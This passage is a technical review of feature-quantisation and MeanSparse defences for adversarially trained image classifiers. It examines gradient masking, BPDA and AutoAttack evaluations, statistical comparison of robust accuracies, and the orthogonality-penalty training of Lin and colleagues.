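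Attacks that use no gradients provide an independent check on gradient-based ones. Square Attack searches at random, guided by the class scores, and RayS uses only the predicted class. One defence that Croce and colleagues tested adjusted each image in a way that made the network more confident in the answer it had already chosen. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%, but accuracy under RayS was 66.6%, the same as without the defence. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, random search is usually weaker than PGD. In Gupta and Ajanthan's tests, for example, accuracy was 54.05% under Square Attack and 48.73% under PGD. If Square Attack does better than BPDA on a quantised network, the BPDA attack needs to be improved.

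### What BPDA and AutoAttack cannot do

Tramèr and colleagues warn against using BPDA as a general-purpose method for functions without gradients. It works only if the function is "almost differentiable", meaning that a smooth function closely approximates it. They reached this conclusion after studying a defence that counts how many attack steps it takes to change the network's answer, a quantity with no obvious smooth approximation.

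They also found a case where the identity seemed a suitable approximation but was a poor one. ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it, but the reconstruction was not close to the original. BPDA alone reduced the accuracy of a normally trained version to 35%, and averaging over 40 random deletions at each step reduced it to 15%. A quantiser with β = 8 is much easier to approximate, since its output always lies within 0.125 of its input. The approximation gets worse as β falls, so gradient masking could make a coarse quantiser look more robust than a fine one.

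This work is still necessary when using AutoAttack. Its gradient-based attacks fail on an unmodified quantiser just as PGD does, which leaves only Square Attack. RobustBench excludes models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero. AutoAttack may also miss weaknesses in defences it can handle. Tramèr and colleagues report that it had been run on four of the defences they broke, and that on two of those four it succeeded only partially while their own attacks succeeded completely.

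More recent work follows similar practice. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) proposes a defence that, like a quantiser, changes a trained network's intermediate features. It predicts a class from several noisy copies of the image, then runs the image again with the features that matter little for that class switched off. Kulkarni and Weng followed the recommendations of Croce and colleagues and designed an ensemble of attacks against their own method. The average gain was 2.6 points for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench's standard test and 1.5 points under the adaptive attacks. In 2026, Bunzel's collection of robust models still used AutoAttack results, and *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* used AutoPGD.

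Past results suggest that such additions will help little. Of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues attacked, five were built on networks that were already robust, and none of those five made its network more robust.

### How masking shows in the numbers

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
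- An attack without access to the network succeeds more often than one with full access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- Raising δ does not raise the success rate, or an attack with no limit leaves some images correctly classified.

The results that Rakin, Yi and colleagues reported in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) show several of these signs. They quantised the features throughout adversarially trained networks. Their fixed quantiser applies tanh, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and then rounds to evenly spaced levels. With 2 bits, the levels are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A second version learns the thresholds between levels during training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 48.70% at full precision, 70.51% with the fixed 2-bit quantiser and 79.83% with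 learned thresholds.

These gains are suspiciously large, and other results in the paper are also suspicious. The network with learned 2-bit thresholds was less accurate against a one-step attack (76.37%) than against PGD (79.83%). Adversarial examples made on a separate VGG-16 reduced its accuracy further, to 60.46%. An attack that estimates gradients from small changes in the input succeeded on 81.75% of images at full precision but on none with quantisation. Rakin and colleagues took this as evidence of robustness, but they also said the attack failed because it could not estimate the gradient through the quantiser, which is gradient masking.

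Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2-bit features and added a version that uses ReLU6 instead of tanh. For the black-box test, they made adversarial examples using a separate, adversarially trained VGG-16.

| ResNet-18, PGD training | Clean | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| Tanh, 2 bits | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| ReLU6, 2 bits | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

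At full precision, access to the network makes the attack much stronger, as expected, but with tanh quantisation the attack is stronger without access. Tanh quantisation appears to raise accuracy by 20.5 points under white-box attack, but lowers it by 4 points under black-box attack. The true robust accuracy of the tanh network is at most 61.57%, and probably well below that, because the black-box attack is weak.

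Lin and colleagues blame tanh more than the rounding. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, and the gradient shrinks again at every layer where features are that large. BPDA replaces the slope of the rounding step but not the slope of tanh. The ReLU6 network shows no reversal, which supports this explanation. Rounding doesn't help that network either, since its accuracy is slightly lower than at full precision under white-box attack and 6 points lower under black-box attack.

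These signs can reveal severe masking, but they can't rule out mild masking. If masking adds two points to a network's white-box accuracy, the white-box attack will still be far stronger than the black-box one, and none of the other signs will appear. A small gain therefore needs a stricter comparison.

### Judging a small gain

An image counts as robustly classified only if it survives every attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst attack for each image, instead of reporting the accuracy under each attack and choosing the lowest. Suppose BPDA and a transfer attack each fool a network on 46 of 100 images, and 42 of those are the same. Either attack alone gives 54% accuracy, but together they fool the network on 50 images, so its accuracy is 50%. In symbols,

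$$A=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,r_{i,a}$$

where $r_{i,a}$ is 1 if the network classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The network without the quantiser needs an equally thorough set of attacks. Otherwise extra attempts against one network will make the other look more robust.

The comparison should also use the same test images for both networks. Let b be the number of images that only the quantised network classifies correctly under attack, and c the number that only the original does. The gain is (b − c)/n, and if it is small its standard error is approximately

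$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If 3% of 10,000 images change outcome, the standard error of the paired accuracy difference is √300/10,000, or about 0.17 percentage points. If 200 of those images become correct and 100 become incorrect, accuracy rises by 1 point, nearly six standard errors. Treating the two accuracies as independent measurements near 50% would give a standard error of 0.71 points, and the same gain would look like noise. With 1,000 images and the same 3% rate of change, the paired standard error rises to 0.55 points.

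This figure covers only the choice of test images. Retraining the network with a different random seed could change the gain by more, so a claim about quantisers in general needs several trained networks. Trying many settings also inflates the best result. If 15 combinations of block and β had no real effect and independent errors of 0.17 points, the best would still show a gain of about 0.3 points on average. Choosing the setting on one set of images and measuring the gain on another avoids this.

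A gain that passes these tests may still come from something other than removing disturbances. The floor function shifts values down on average and adds an error that varies. Either effect could change accuracy, so each needs its own control.

The first control subtracts half a step, 1/(2β), from every feature without rounding. In a ReLU network, it should leave exact zeros unchanged, as the floor does. This control discards hardly any information and has ordinary gradients, so plain PGD can attack it. If it matches the quantiser's gain, the benefit comes from shifting the features, and adjusting a bias in the network would work as well.

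The second control subtracts a random number between 0 and 1/β from each feature, which gives the same average shift and, for evenly spread features, the same error variance, 1/(12β²). If the features are not evenly spread, the tester can measure the variance of the rounding error and match it. Fresh noise on every pass can also mask gradients, so the attack has to average over many draws, as it did against ME-Net. If the noisy network is as robust as the quantised one, mapping nearby features to the same value adds no benefit. A quantiser must beat both controls under the strongest attacks to give good evidence that rounding itself removes part of the attack.

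## Adding a quantiser to a trained network: the measured effect

Sridhar and colleagues rounded the output features of one block at a time, without retraining the network. They tested all five blocks of ResNet-18 and all four of WideResNet-28-10, at every training strength and after ordinary training (ε = 0). The main tests used β = 8 and attack strengths from δ = 2 to δ = 12 in steps of two. They ran two attacks on each quantised network, a transfer attack and BPDA, each with 20 steps. The two attacks are the same without a quantiser, so the original network has one result for each δ.

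The networks trained without adversarial examples (ε = 0) are a poor baseline because their training stopped at epoch 50, before the schedule's first learning-rate cut at epoch 75. The best adversarially trained networks come from epochs 76 and 80, just after that cut. The ε = 0 networks have a clean accuracy of about 85.5%, lower than that of the ResNet-18 trained at ε = 1, although adversarial training normally reduces clean accuracy.

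### Gains and losses at β = 8

The table shows accuracy under attack for a few combinations of ε and δ.

| Quantiser after | ε | δ | No quantiser | Transfer | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, conv0 | 0 | 2 | 18.15% | 31.83% | 21.04% |
| | 0 | 8 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| | 2 | 6 | 35.31% | 41.13% | 36.85% |
| | 8 | 8 | 48.77% | 51.00% | 48.74% |
| | 12 | 4 | 65.20% | 63.99% | 62.92% |
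| WideResNet-28-10, init conv | 2 | 6 | 39.50% | 39.40% | 39.30% |
| | 8 | 8 | 53.72% | 53.80% | 53.84% |
| | 12 | 4 | 66.20% | 65.87% | 65.81% |
| WideResNet-28-10, layer[0] | 2 | 6 | 39.50% | 40.42% | 40.28% |
| | 8 | 8 | 53.72% | 53.92% | 54.13% |
| | 12 | 4 | 66.20% | 65.97% | 66.06% |

Rounding after ResNet-18's first convolution gives the largest gains, but they depend heavily on the attack. At ε = 2 and δ = 6, it adds 5.8 points under the transfer attack but only 1.5 under BPDA. At ε = 8 and δ = 8, it adds 2.2 points under the transfer attack and nothing under BPDA. BPDA was the stronger attack on this block for every combination of δ and ε from 1 upwards, so its figures are the ones to judge the block by.

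Adding a quantiser does not replace adversarial training. At ε = 0 and δ = 8, the network gets every image wrong with or without the quantiser. At δ = 2, the quantiser appears to add almost 14 points under the transfer attack, but fewer than 3 of them remain under BPDA.

In WideResNet-28-10, rounding after the first convolution changes accuracy by less than 0.4 points in every test at β = 8. Rounding after the first block, layer[0], has a slightly larger effect, with a maximum gain of 0.92 points for the network trained at ε = 2 and attacked at δ = 6.

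Under BPDA, rounding after conv0 usually helps only when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. Excluding ε = 0, the quantiser lowers accuracy in 35 of the 36 combinations with a seen attack (δ at most ε) and raises it in 30 of the 36 with an unseen one. Sridhar and colleagues' claim that rounding helps against both kinds of attack therefore does not hold after conv0, where they report the largest gains. They did notice losses at δ = 2 in strongly trained networks, which they describe as minimal and attribute to lost resolution.

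The losses do seem to come from lost resolution. At ε = 12 the quantiser lowers clean accuracy by 2.9 points, and accuracy under attack by 2.6 points at δ = 2, 2.3 at δ = 4 and 0.5 at δ = 12. Stronger attacks leave fewer correctly classified images for the rounding to turn into errors. At ε = 2 the quantiser lowers clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, and it raises accuracy under attack by 1.1 points at δ = 4 and 1.5 at δ = 6.

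These gains in weakly trained networks are too regular to be chance. Even if rounding changed the outcome for a tenth of the 10,000 test images, the standard error of the difference would be only about 0.3 points. Sridhar and colleagues trained a separate network for each ε, and the conv0 quantiser adds 0.6 to 1.5 points under BPDA at δ = 8 in all five networks from ε = 1 to 5. A defender may not know in advance how strong an attack will be, and one who trained at ε = 4 and then faced δ = 8 would gain 1.2 points from the quantiser without retraining. Sridhar and colleagues rightly note that testing at a single ε could have hidden this pattern.

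### Changing β

A coarser quantiser produces much larger gains under the transfer attack. The next table gives results for the conv0 quantiser in ResNet-18 as β decreases. Each pair of columns shows one network's clean accuracy and its accuracy under the transfer attack.

| β | ε = 2: clean | ε = 2: δ = 6 | ε = 8: clean | ε = 8: δ = 8 | ε = 12: clean | ε = 12: δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
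| No quantiser | 91.79% | 35.31% | 83.63% | 48.77% | 76.50% | 65.20% |
| 12 | 91.0% | 38.93% | 82.5% | 50.11% | 74.9% | 64.78% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 39.76% | 82.3% | 50.43% | 74.5% | 64.42% |
| 8 | 90.7% | 41.13% | 82.0% | 51.00% | 73.6% | 63.99% |
| 6 | 89.7% | 43.82% | 80.0% | 51.52% | 72.0% | 62.84% |
| 4 | 86.7% | 49.38% | 81.0% | 52.05% | 73.5% | 58.93% |

At ε = 2, the quantiser with β = 4 appears to add 14 points. But Sridhar and colleagues report BPDA results only for β = 8, where BPDA removed about three quarters of the gain for this network and attack. A coarser quantiser also changes the network more, so adversarial images made for the original network work less well against the quantised one. This mismatch could explain part of the rise from β = 12 to β = 4. The tests therefore do not show which β is best against an attacker who knows about the quantiser.

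The clean accuracies at β = 4 also look wrong for this block. They jump from 82.3% at ε = 5 to 85.0% at ε = 6, while clean accuracy falls in all the other rows of the paper's table. They then stay above the values for β = 6, even though rounding is coarser at β = 4. Accuracy under the weak transfer attack at δ = 2 falls over the same step, from 75.89% to 73.23%. For ε = 6 and above, the quantiser at β = 4 probably reduces clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

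The same β can be coarser for one block's features than for another's, and the drop in clean accuracy is a rough measure of the difference. At ε = 8 and β = 8, rounding after conv0 lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 points for the other four blocks. In WideResNet-28-10, rounding after the first convolution lowers it by less than 0.1 points in the same setting. The conv0 quantiser may have the largest effect because it discards the most information.

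Comparing blocks at a similar clean cost tests this idea:

| ResNet-18 at ε = 8 | β | Clean | Transfer, δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv0 | 12 | 82.5% | 50.11% |
| layer1 | 4 | 82.0% | 50.11% |
| layer2 | 4 | 82.2% | 50.16% |
| layer3 | 4 | 83.1% | 50.65% |

At this training strength, the first convolution (conv0) has no advantage over the later blocks, and layer3 gives a larger gain with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. For the network trained at ε = 2 and attacked at δ = 6, conv0 does keep an advantage. With β = 12 it reaches 38.93% accuracy under attack and loses 0.8 points of clean accuracy, while layer1 with β = 4 reaches 37.31% and loses 0.4, and layer3 reaches 35.71% and loses 0.5. Both comparisons use the transfer attack, which overstates the robustness of conv0 more than that of any other block.

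### Which block does best under the stronger attack

Sridhar and colleagues do not report the share of images classified correctly under both attacks, but it cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies. The table shows this lower accuracy minus that of the original ResNet-18, in percentage points, at β = 8. The averages cover ε = 1 to 12.

| Quantiser after | Average, 36 seen attacks | Average, 36 unseen attacks | ε = 8, δ = 8 |
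|---|---|---|---|
| conv0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −0.03 |
| layer1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.51 |
| layer2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.56 |
| layer3 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.79 |
| layer4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.07 |

Over all 72 combinations, rounding after the first convolution is the worst choice and rounding after layer2 or layer3 is the best. The layer3 quantiser raises the lower accuracy in 63 of the 72 and lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.2 points at ε = 8. These results give some support to rounding features, but not to rounding them early. In WideResNet-28-10, the layer[0] quantiser gives no average gain against seen attacks and a gain of about 0.4 points against unseen ones.

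The transfer attack matters because it lowers accuracy more than BPDA in 64 of the 72 combinations for layer4. This is a sign of gradient masking, since BPDA is designed for the quantiser and the transfer attack ignores it. At ε = 8 and δ = 8, accuracy after rounding at layer4 is 49.56% under BPDA and 48.84% under the transfer attack. The gap is wider in strongly trained networks. At ε = 12 and δ = 10, rounding appears to gain 1.3 points over the original network under BPDA but loses 0.1 under the transfer attack.

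If BPDA was too weak at layer4, it may also have been too weak at layer2 and layer3. The transfer attack and BPDA give similar accuracies at those two layers, but this is only weak evidence that both are close to the strongest possible attack, because a transfer attack cannot adjust to the quantiser. A better attack could eliminate the gains of 0.5 to 0.8 points at ε = 8 and δ = 8.

The comparison has a small bias in the other direction, because the quantised network is tested against two attacks and the original against only one. Repeating PGD changes the result slightly. Sridhar and colleagues report figures for the original ResNet-18 at δ = ε in two places, and the two sets differ by up to 0.21 points. Taking the lower of two runs could therefore hide a gain of about 0.1 points, but not the losses after conv0.

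The quantiser positions also do not match the single convolutions in the analysis of filter weights. ResNet-18's quantisers come after 1, 5, 9, 13 or 17 of its main 3×3 convolutions, and WideResNet-28-10's after 1, 9, 17 or 25. None directly follows the second convolution, so the experiment does not test whether that convolution is special. The first convolution's filter weights stand out in both networks, but rounding after it has a clear effect in only one.

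### Two sets of clean accuracies

The paper reports two different sets of clean accuracies for what appear to be the same networks. It gives one set when describing the adversarially trained networks and uses the other as the baseline for the quantised ones.

| ResNet-18, ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the training results | 88.25% | 88.79% | 88.09% | 86.35% | 84.63% | 83.32% | 83.50% |
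| With the quantisation results | 92.25% | 91.79% | 89.09% | 86.35% | 83.63% | 80.32% | 76.50% |

Every difference is a whole number of percentage points. The same is true of WideResNet-28-10, where the two figures at ε = 12 are 82.83% and 75.83%. A second measurement would have changed the decimals too, so the most likely cause is an error in preparing one of the tables.

The second set is more plausible. Sridhar and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with common corruptions such as blur and fog. The ResNet-18 trained at ε = 1 correctly classified 90.62% of the images with altered brightness. Its clean accuracy is lower than that in the first set, which is unlikely, but higher in the second, at 92.25%. Other work also finds that clean accuracy falls steeply as ε rises. *SORA* (2026) compares fast methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and the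 clean accuracy of its own method drops from 87.85% at ε = 4 to 72.18% at ε = 12. For ResNet-18, the fall is 12.6 points in the second set but only 4.6 in the first.

The choice of baseline figures affects two of the paper's conclusions. Sridhar and colleagues say that their networks all have similar clean accuracies, around 85%, which makes a high ε appear to reduce clean accuracy very little. In the second set of figures, clean accuracy falls by 7 points from ε = 8 to ε = 12. The accuracy lost to the quantiser also depends on the baseline. At ε = 12 and β = 8, clean accuracy after rounding at conv0 is 73.6%, which is 2.9 points below the second baseline figure but 9.9 below the first.

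### Rounding compared with stronger training

The same experiments show how much one can gain by changing the training strength instead. For ResNet-18 without a quantiser, with clean accuracy from the second set, the results are:

| ε | Clean | δ = 2 | δ = 4 | δ = 6 | δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.79% | 77.85% | 56.39% | 35.31% | 19.37% |
| 4 | 89.09% | 79.08% | 65.46% | 50.31% | 36.20% |
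| 6 | 86.35% | 77.77% | 67.82% | 55.59% | 44.29% |
| 8 | 83.63% | 76.69% | 68.50% | 58.60% | 48.77% |
| 10 | 80.32% | 74.13% | 66.88% | 59.12% | 51.08% |
| 12 | 76.50% | 71.01% | 65.20% | 58.97% | 52.53% |

Training at ε = 8 instead of ε = 2 raises accuracy at δ = 6 from 35.31% to 58.60%, a gain of 23 points. Adding the conv0 quantiser to the ε = 2 network raises accuracy under BPDA by 1.5 points. Stronger training lowers clean accuracy more than the quantiser does, but it adds more robustness for each point lost. Going from ε = 2 to ε = 3 lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points and adds 9.2 points at δ = 6, while the quantiser lowers clean accuracy by 1.1 points for its 1.5-point gain.

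If a defender knows the attack strength and can choose any of the twelve adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the best network with a conv0 quantiser is less accurate under BPDA than the best network without one. The gap is between 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points at every δ tested. At δ = 8, the best accuracies are 51.15% with the quantiser and 52.53% without. The quantiser helps mainly when the network was trained for a weaker attack than it faces and cannot be retrained.

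The table also illustrates the paper's other proposal, which Sridhar and colleagues call overdesigning: training at an ε somewhat above the expected δ, and raising ε until the error on validation images starts to increase. At δ = 2 the best ResNet-18 was trained at ε = 4, at δ = 4 it was trained at ε = 8, and at δ = 8 it was trained at ε = 12. Because 12 was the highest value tried, the best ε for δ = 8 could be higher.

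They find it surprising that the network trained at the highest ε is not best against every weaker attack, but the fall in clean accuracy helps explain this. A network's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy if the attacker may leave an image unchanged. The ResNet-18 trained at ε = 12 has 76.50% clean accuracy, so it could not match the 79.08% that the network trained at ε = 4 reaches at δ = 2.

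The best ε is less certain than the general pattern. For δ = 6, the paper's main text gives 11, an appendix gives 9, and the tables show the highest accuracy at 10. From ε = 8 to ε = 12, accuracy at δ = 6 varies by only about half a point, which could be due to the random seed. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same kind of WideResNet-28-10 ten times at ε = 8, robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points and clean accuracy by ±1.20.

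Other studies support the pattern. Gowal and colleagues found that training at ε = 8.8 or 9.6 raised robust accuracy at δ = 8 from 50.80% to 51.65% and 51.81% respectively, measured with much stronger attacks than PGD-20. *CAT* (2020) reported that accuracy against a small attack, about δ = 2.6, fell from 69.79% to 66.04% when the training strength was too large. It attributes the drop to a wider gap between training and test performance. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gave each training image its own ε. The average settled around 11, although some images stayed below 8. No single ε suits every image, because an image close to another class can tolerate only a small change.

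A high ε does not help with ordinary image corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, Sridhar and colleagues found the highest average accuracy at ε = 2 for both networks, 81.97% for ResNet-18 and 84.0% for WideResNet-28-10. By ε = 12, accuracy had fallen to 69.37% and 68.48%. They attribute the fall to features lying closer to zero before the last activation function, where a disturbance can more easily change their sign. Lower clean accuracy seems enough to explain it, since ResNet-18 lost 12.6 points on corrupted images and 15.3 on clean ones between ε = 2 and ε = 12. The paper has no results for quantised networks on these corruptions.

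### The missing tests

Sridhar and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, restart their attacks from several random points, or repeat the training with different seeds. The lack of stronger attacks is the most serious of these gaps.

For an ordinary adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, Gowal and colleagues measured 53.87% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 50.80% under their stronger set of attacks. That 3-point drop is larger than any gain from the quantiser under BPDA at β = 8 in an adversarially trained network. The gain would survive if stronger attacks lowered the accuracy of the original and quantised networks equally, but they may lower it by different amounts. In another experiment by Gowal and colleagues, changing the loss that training uses to find adversarial examples produced a network that was 0.85 points more accurate than the ordinary one under PGD but 2 points less accurate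 under the stronger attacks.

The lack of repeated training runs matters less for measuring the quantiser's effect than for choosing ε. The original and quantised networks share weights, so a lucky or unlucky run affects both. The networks trained at neighbouring values of ε also serve as rough repeats, and they show similar effects. A few extra runs at one ε would still help determine whether the average gain of 0.2 points from quantising after layer3 is real.

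### A related method with stronger tests

There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. The closest later work is by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who do not cite it. They also add an operator to an adversarially trained network without changing its weights, but it flattens only one part of each feature's range:

$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le t\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

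Here, a is a value about to enter an activation function, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training images, and t sets the width of the flat region. For example, if a channel has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, and t = 0.25, every value from 0.35 to 0.45 becomes 0.4 and all other values stay the same.

This design avoids two weaknesses of the scaled floor. The width adjusts to the scale of each channel, so the same t has a similar effect throughout the network. The flat region also lies around the mean, where Amini and colleagues expect values to be most common and least informative, whereas the scaled floor's boundaries do not depend on where the features lie. Values near an edge of the flat region can still jump by tσ, but each channel has only two edges.

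Amini and colleagues placed the operator before almost every activation function in several of the most robust networks on RobustBench. On CIFAR-10 it raised the best network's accuracy under AutoAttack at δ = 8 from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%. These are also the figures for the most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 collection. On ImageNet, the best network improved from 59.56% to 62.12%.

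Such gains do not seem to come from choosing t to suit the test images, though doing so could inflate them. For one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy on the training images was highest at t = 0.20. Using that value on the test images raised accuracy under a strong version of PGD from 73.87% to 74.52%. Raising t further eventually lowered accuracy, which was 72.37% at t = 0.50.

The operator has zero gradient inside the flat region, and Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients and could explain part of the gain under white-box attacks. They therefore also tested black-box attacks, and the operator still helped. In a further test, an adaptive attacker knew each operator's location, mean and variance. This attack lowered accuracy slightly, but the network stayed more robust than the original.

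Like Sridhar and colleagues, they found that the operator did not bring the expected improvement in networks without adversarial training. They also found that placing it before a single activation function gave only a limited gain, and most of the benefit came from using it throughout the network.

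## Changing the network or the operator so that it removes more noise

MeanSparse tries to remove more of the disturbance by fitting the operator to the features. Amini and colleagues reported gains with it on CIFAR-10, but these have since disappeared under a stronger attack. Lin and colleagues instead kept an ordinary quantiser and trained the network so that disturbances would still be small when they reached the quantiser. Their gains are larger, but most of them seem to come from the training penalty rather than the rounding, and the attacks they tested against were weak by present standards.

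### What flattening the middle of a channel removes

In the earlier example of MeanSparse, with t = 0.25, every value from 0.35 to 0.45 became the channel's mean, 0.4. Suppose an attack raises every value by 0.02:

| Clean value | Attacked value | Clean output | Attacked output | Change after MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
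| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The operator removes the first change, triples the second and leaves the third alone. Its average effect depends on how many values lie inside the flat region and how many lie near its edges. For a small change d, the operator reduces the average change by the fraction

$$R=P(|a-\mu|\le t\sigma)-t\sigma\,\big[p(\mu-t\sigma)+p(\mu+t\sigma)\big]$$

The symbols a, μ, σ and t are defined as in MeanSparse, and p is the density of the channel's values. The first term is the share of values in the flat region, where small changes vanish. The second term measures the harm done at the edges of that region. A value crosses an edge with a probability of d times the bracketed expression, and each crossing changes the output by about tσ.

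If the density is constant across the flat region, the two terms cancel and R is zero, just as rounding evenly spread features removes nothing on average. For a normal distribution at t = 0.25, the terms are 19.7% and 19.3%, so the operator removes only 0.4% of the average change. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at its mean, it removes 5%. Amini and colleagues expected values to be most common near the mean, but the operator removes much of the change only if the density peaks sharply there.

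MeanSparse at least enlarges disturbances less than the scaled floor does. In the example above, with normally distributed values, it multiplies the mean squared change by about 1.5. The scaled floor with β = 8 multiplies it by about 6 for the same change of 0.02 and evenly spread features. Small reductions could also add up over many layers, which would fit Amini and colleagues' finding that one operator alone did little. But every extra operator gives the attacker more edges to target.

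### MeanSparse under a stronger attack

A scaled floor blocks the whole gradient, so plain PGD visibly fails. MeanSparse blocks the gradient only for values in the flat region, about a fifth of them in the normal case. AutoAttack's gradient attacks therefore still perturb the image, but in a slightly wrong direction. BPDA corrects the direction by using the identity in the backward pass.

RobustBench lists results for two MeanSparse networks on CIFAR-10 under two versions of AutoPGD combined with BPDA. A RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, includes a third MeanSparse network. All three use δ = 8.

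| Network | Dataset | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoPGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add between 1.0 and 2.1 points. Under BPDA, every network with MeanSparse is less robust than the original. Two of the losses are small, at 0.61 and 0.41 points, and the networks with MeanSparse faced extra attacks, so these results are stronger evidence that MeanSparse doesn't help than that it does harm. The loss of 2.13 points for RaWideResNet-70-16 is harder to attribute to the extra attacks.

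The network had performed better than the original under Amini and colleagues' own adaptive attack. Evidently, an attack designed with knowledge of a defence can still be too weak if it uses that knowledge poorly. Their ImageNet gain was also measured with AutoAttack, so it is open to the same doubt.

RobustBench marks entries when AutoAttack's automatic diagnostics suggest their robustness is overestimated, but it marked none of these three. Masking that adds only two or three points is too mild to produce the usual signs, yet it is larger than any gain Sridhar and colleagues measured under BPDA in an adversarially trained network.

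A block based on a differential equation, which other researchers added to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, did worse. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 71.28% under AutoAttack, this time with a warning, but as 64.20% after adding adversarial images transferred from the original network, which is below the original network's 66.56%.

### Training the network to shrink disturbances

Lin and colleagues found that rounding after a first layer reduced only small disturbances, so they tried to keep disturbances small at every layer. If no layer has a gain above 1, a disturbance cannot grow as it passes through the network. They measured the size of a change by its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In this norm, a matrix's gain is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector.

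Computing singular values throughout training would take too long. Lin and colleagues instead push the rows of each weight matrix towards being orthogonal and of length 1, which makes every singular value equal to 1. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\|W_l^{\top}W_l-I\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $W_l$ is the weight matrix of layer l, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A convolution's matrix has one row per filter, so a 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 64 rows of 576 weights.

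Apart from a constant, the penalty on one matrix is the sum of (s² − 1)² over its singular values s. A singular value of 2 adds 9 and one of 1.1 adds only 0.04, so the penalty acts mainly on the directions the layer stretches most. It also raises singular values below 1, which helps the layer preserve information.

With 64 rows of 576 weights, the penalty in this formula cannot reach zero, because $W^{\top}W$ is a 576×576 matrix with at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues and so cannot equal the identity. The squared norm is always at least 512, but this remainder is constant and has no effect on training.

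Shortcuts need a separate change because a residual unit adds its input to the output of its convolutions. Even if the convolutions have a gain of 1, the sum can double a disturbance in the input. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the sum with a weighted average with learned weights.

Even perfectly orthogonal rows do not guarantee a gain of at most 1, because the patches under a sliding filter overlap. For example, a single-channel 3×3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has a row of length 1, as the penalty requires, but if all the pixels rise by 0.03, the output rises by 0.09. Since each pixel appears in up to nine patches, a 3×3 convolution with orthogonal rows of length 1 can have a gain as high as 3.

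Batch normalisation creates a second gap because the objective has no term for its multiplier. Training could lower the penalty by shrinking a layer's weights, and normalisation would then restore the scale. The penalty still makes the singular values more equal, and rescaling whole channels generally cannot undo this, so the penalty may reduce amplification without bounding it.

If the gain were at most 1, the disturbance would be tiny compared with the quantiser's step. An attack at δ = 8 that moves all 3,072 colour values by the full amount has an L2 norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Spread evenly over the 163,840 features that leave the first block of a WideResNet-28-10, that is about 0.004 per feature. Lin and colleagues used a one-bit quantiser in their later tests, and its two levels would be 6 apart if they are the ends of the ReLU6 range.

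The method also needs features that lie away from the boundaries between levels. If the features are evenly spread, rounding does not alter the average absolute change, however small the disturbance is. The method has an advantage here over a quantiser added after training, because its network trains with the rounding in place and can adapt to it.

### The straight-through estimator

A quantiser blocks the gradient during training just as it does during an attack. Lin and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which makes the same substitution as BPDA with the identity but uses the resulting gradient to change the weights instead of the image. For a weight w that affects a feature h, with rounded value z = Q(h), the estimated gradient is

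$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial w}\approx\frac{\partial l}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w}$$

Suppose a one-bit quantiser maps features below 3 to 0 and the rest to 6, so a feature of 2.9 becomes 0. Even if a larger output would lower the loss, the exact gradient is zero and the weight never changes. Training with the straight-through estimator raises the feature until it reaches 3 and the output jumps to 6. The estimate is crude because it treats this jump as a gradual rise. ReLU6 still has a slope of zero below 0 and above 6, so no gradient passes back through features outside that range.

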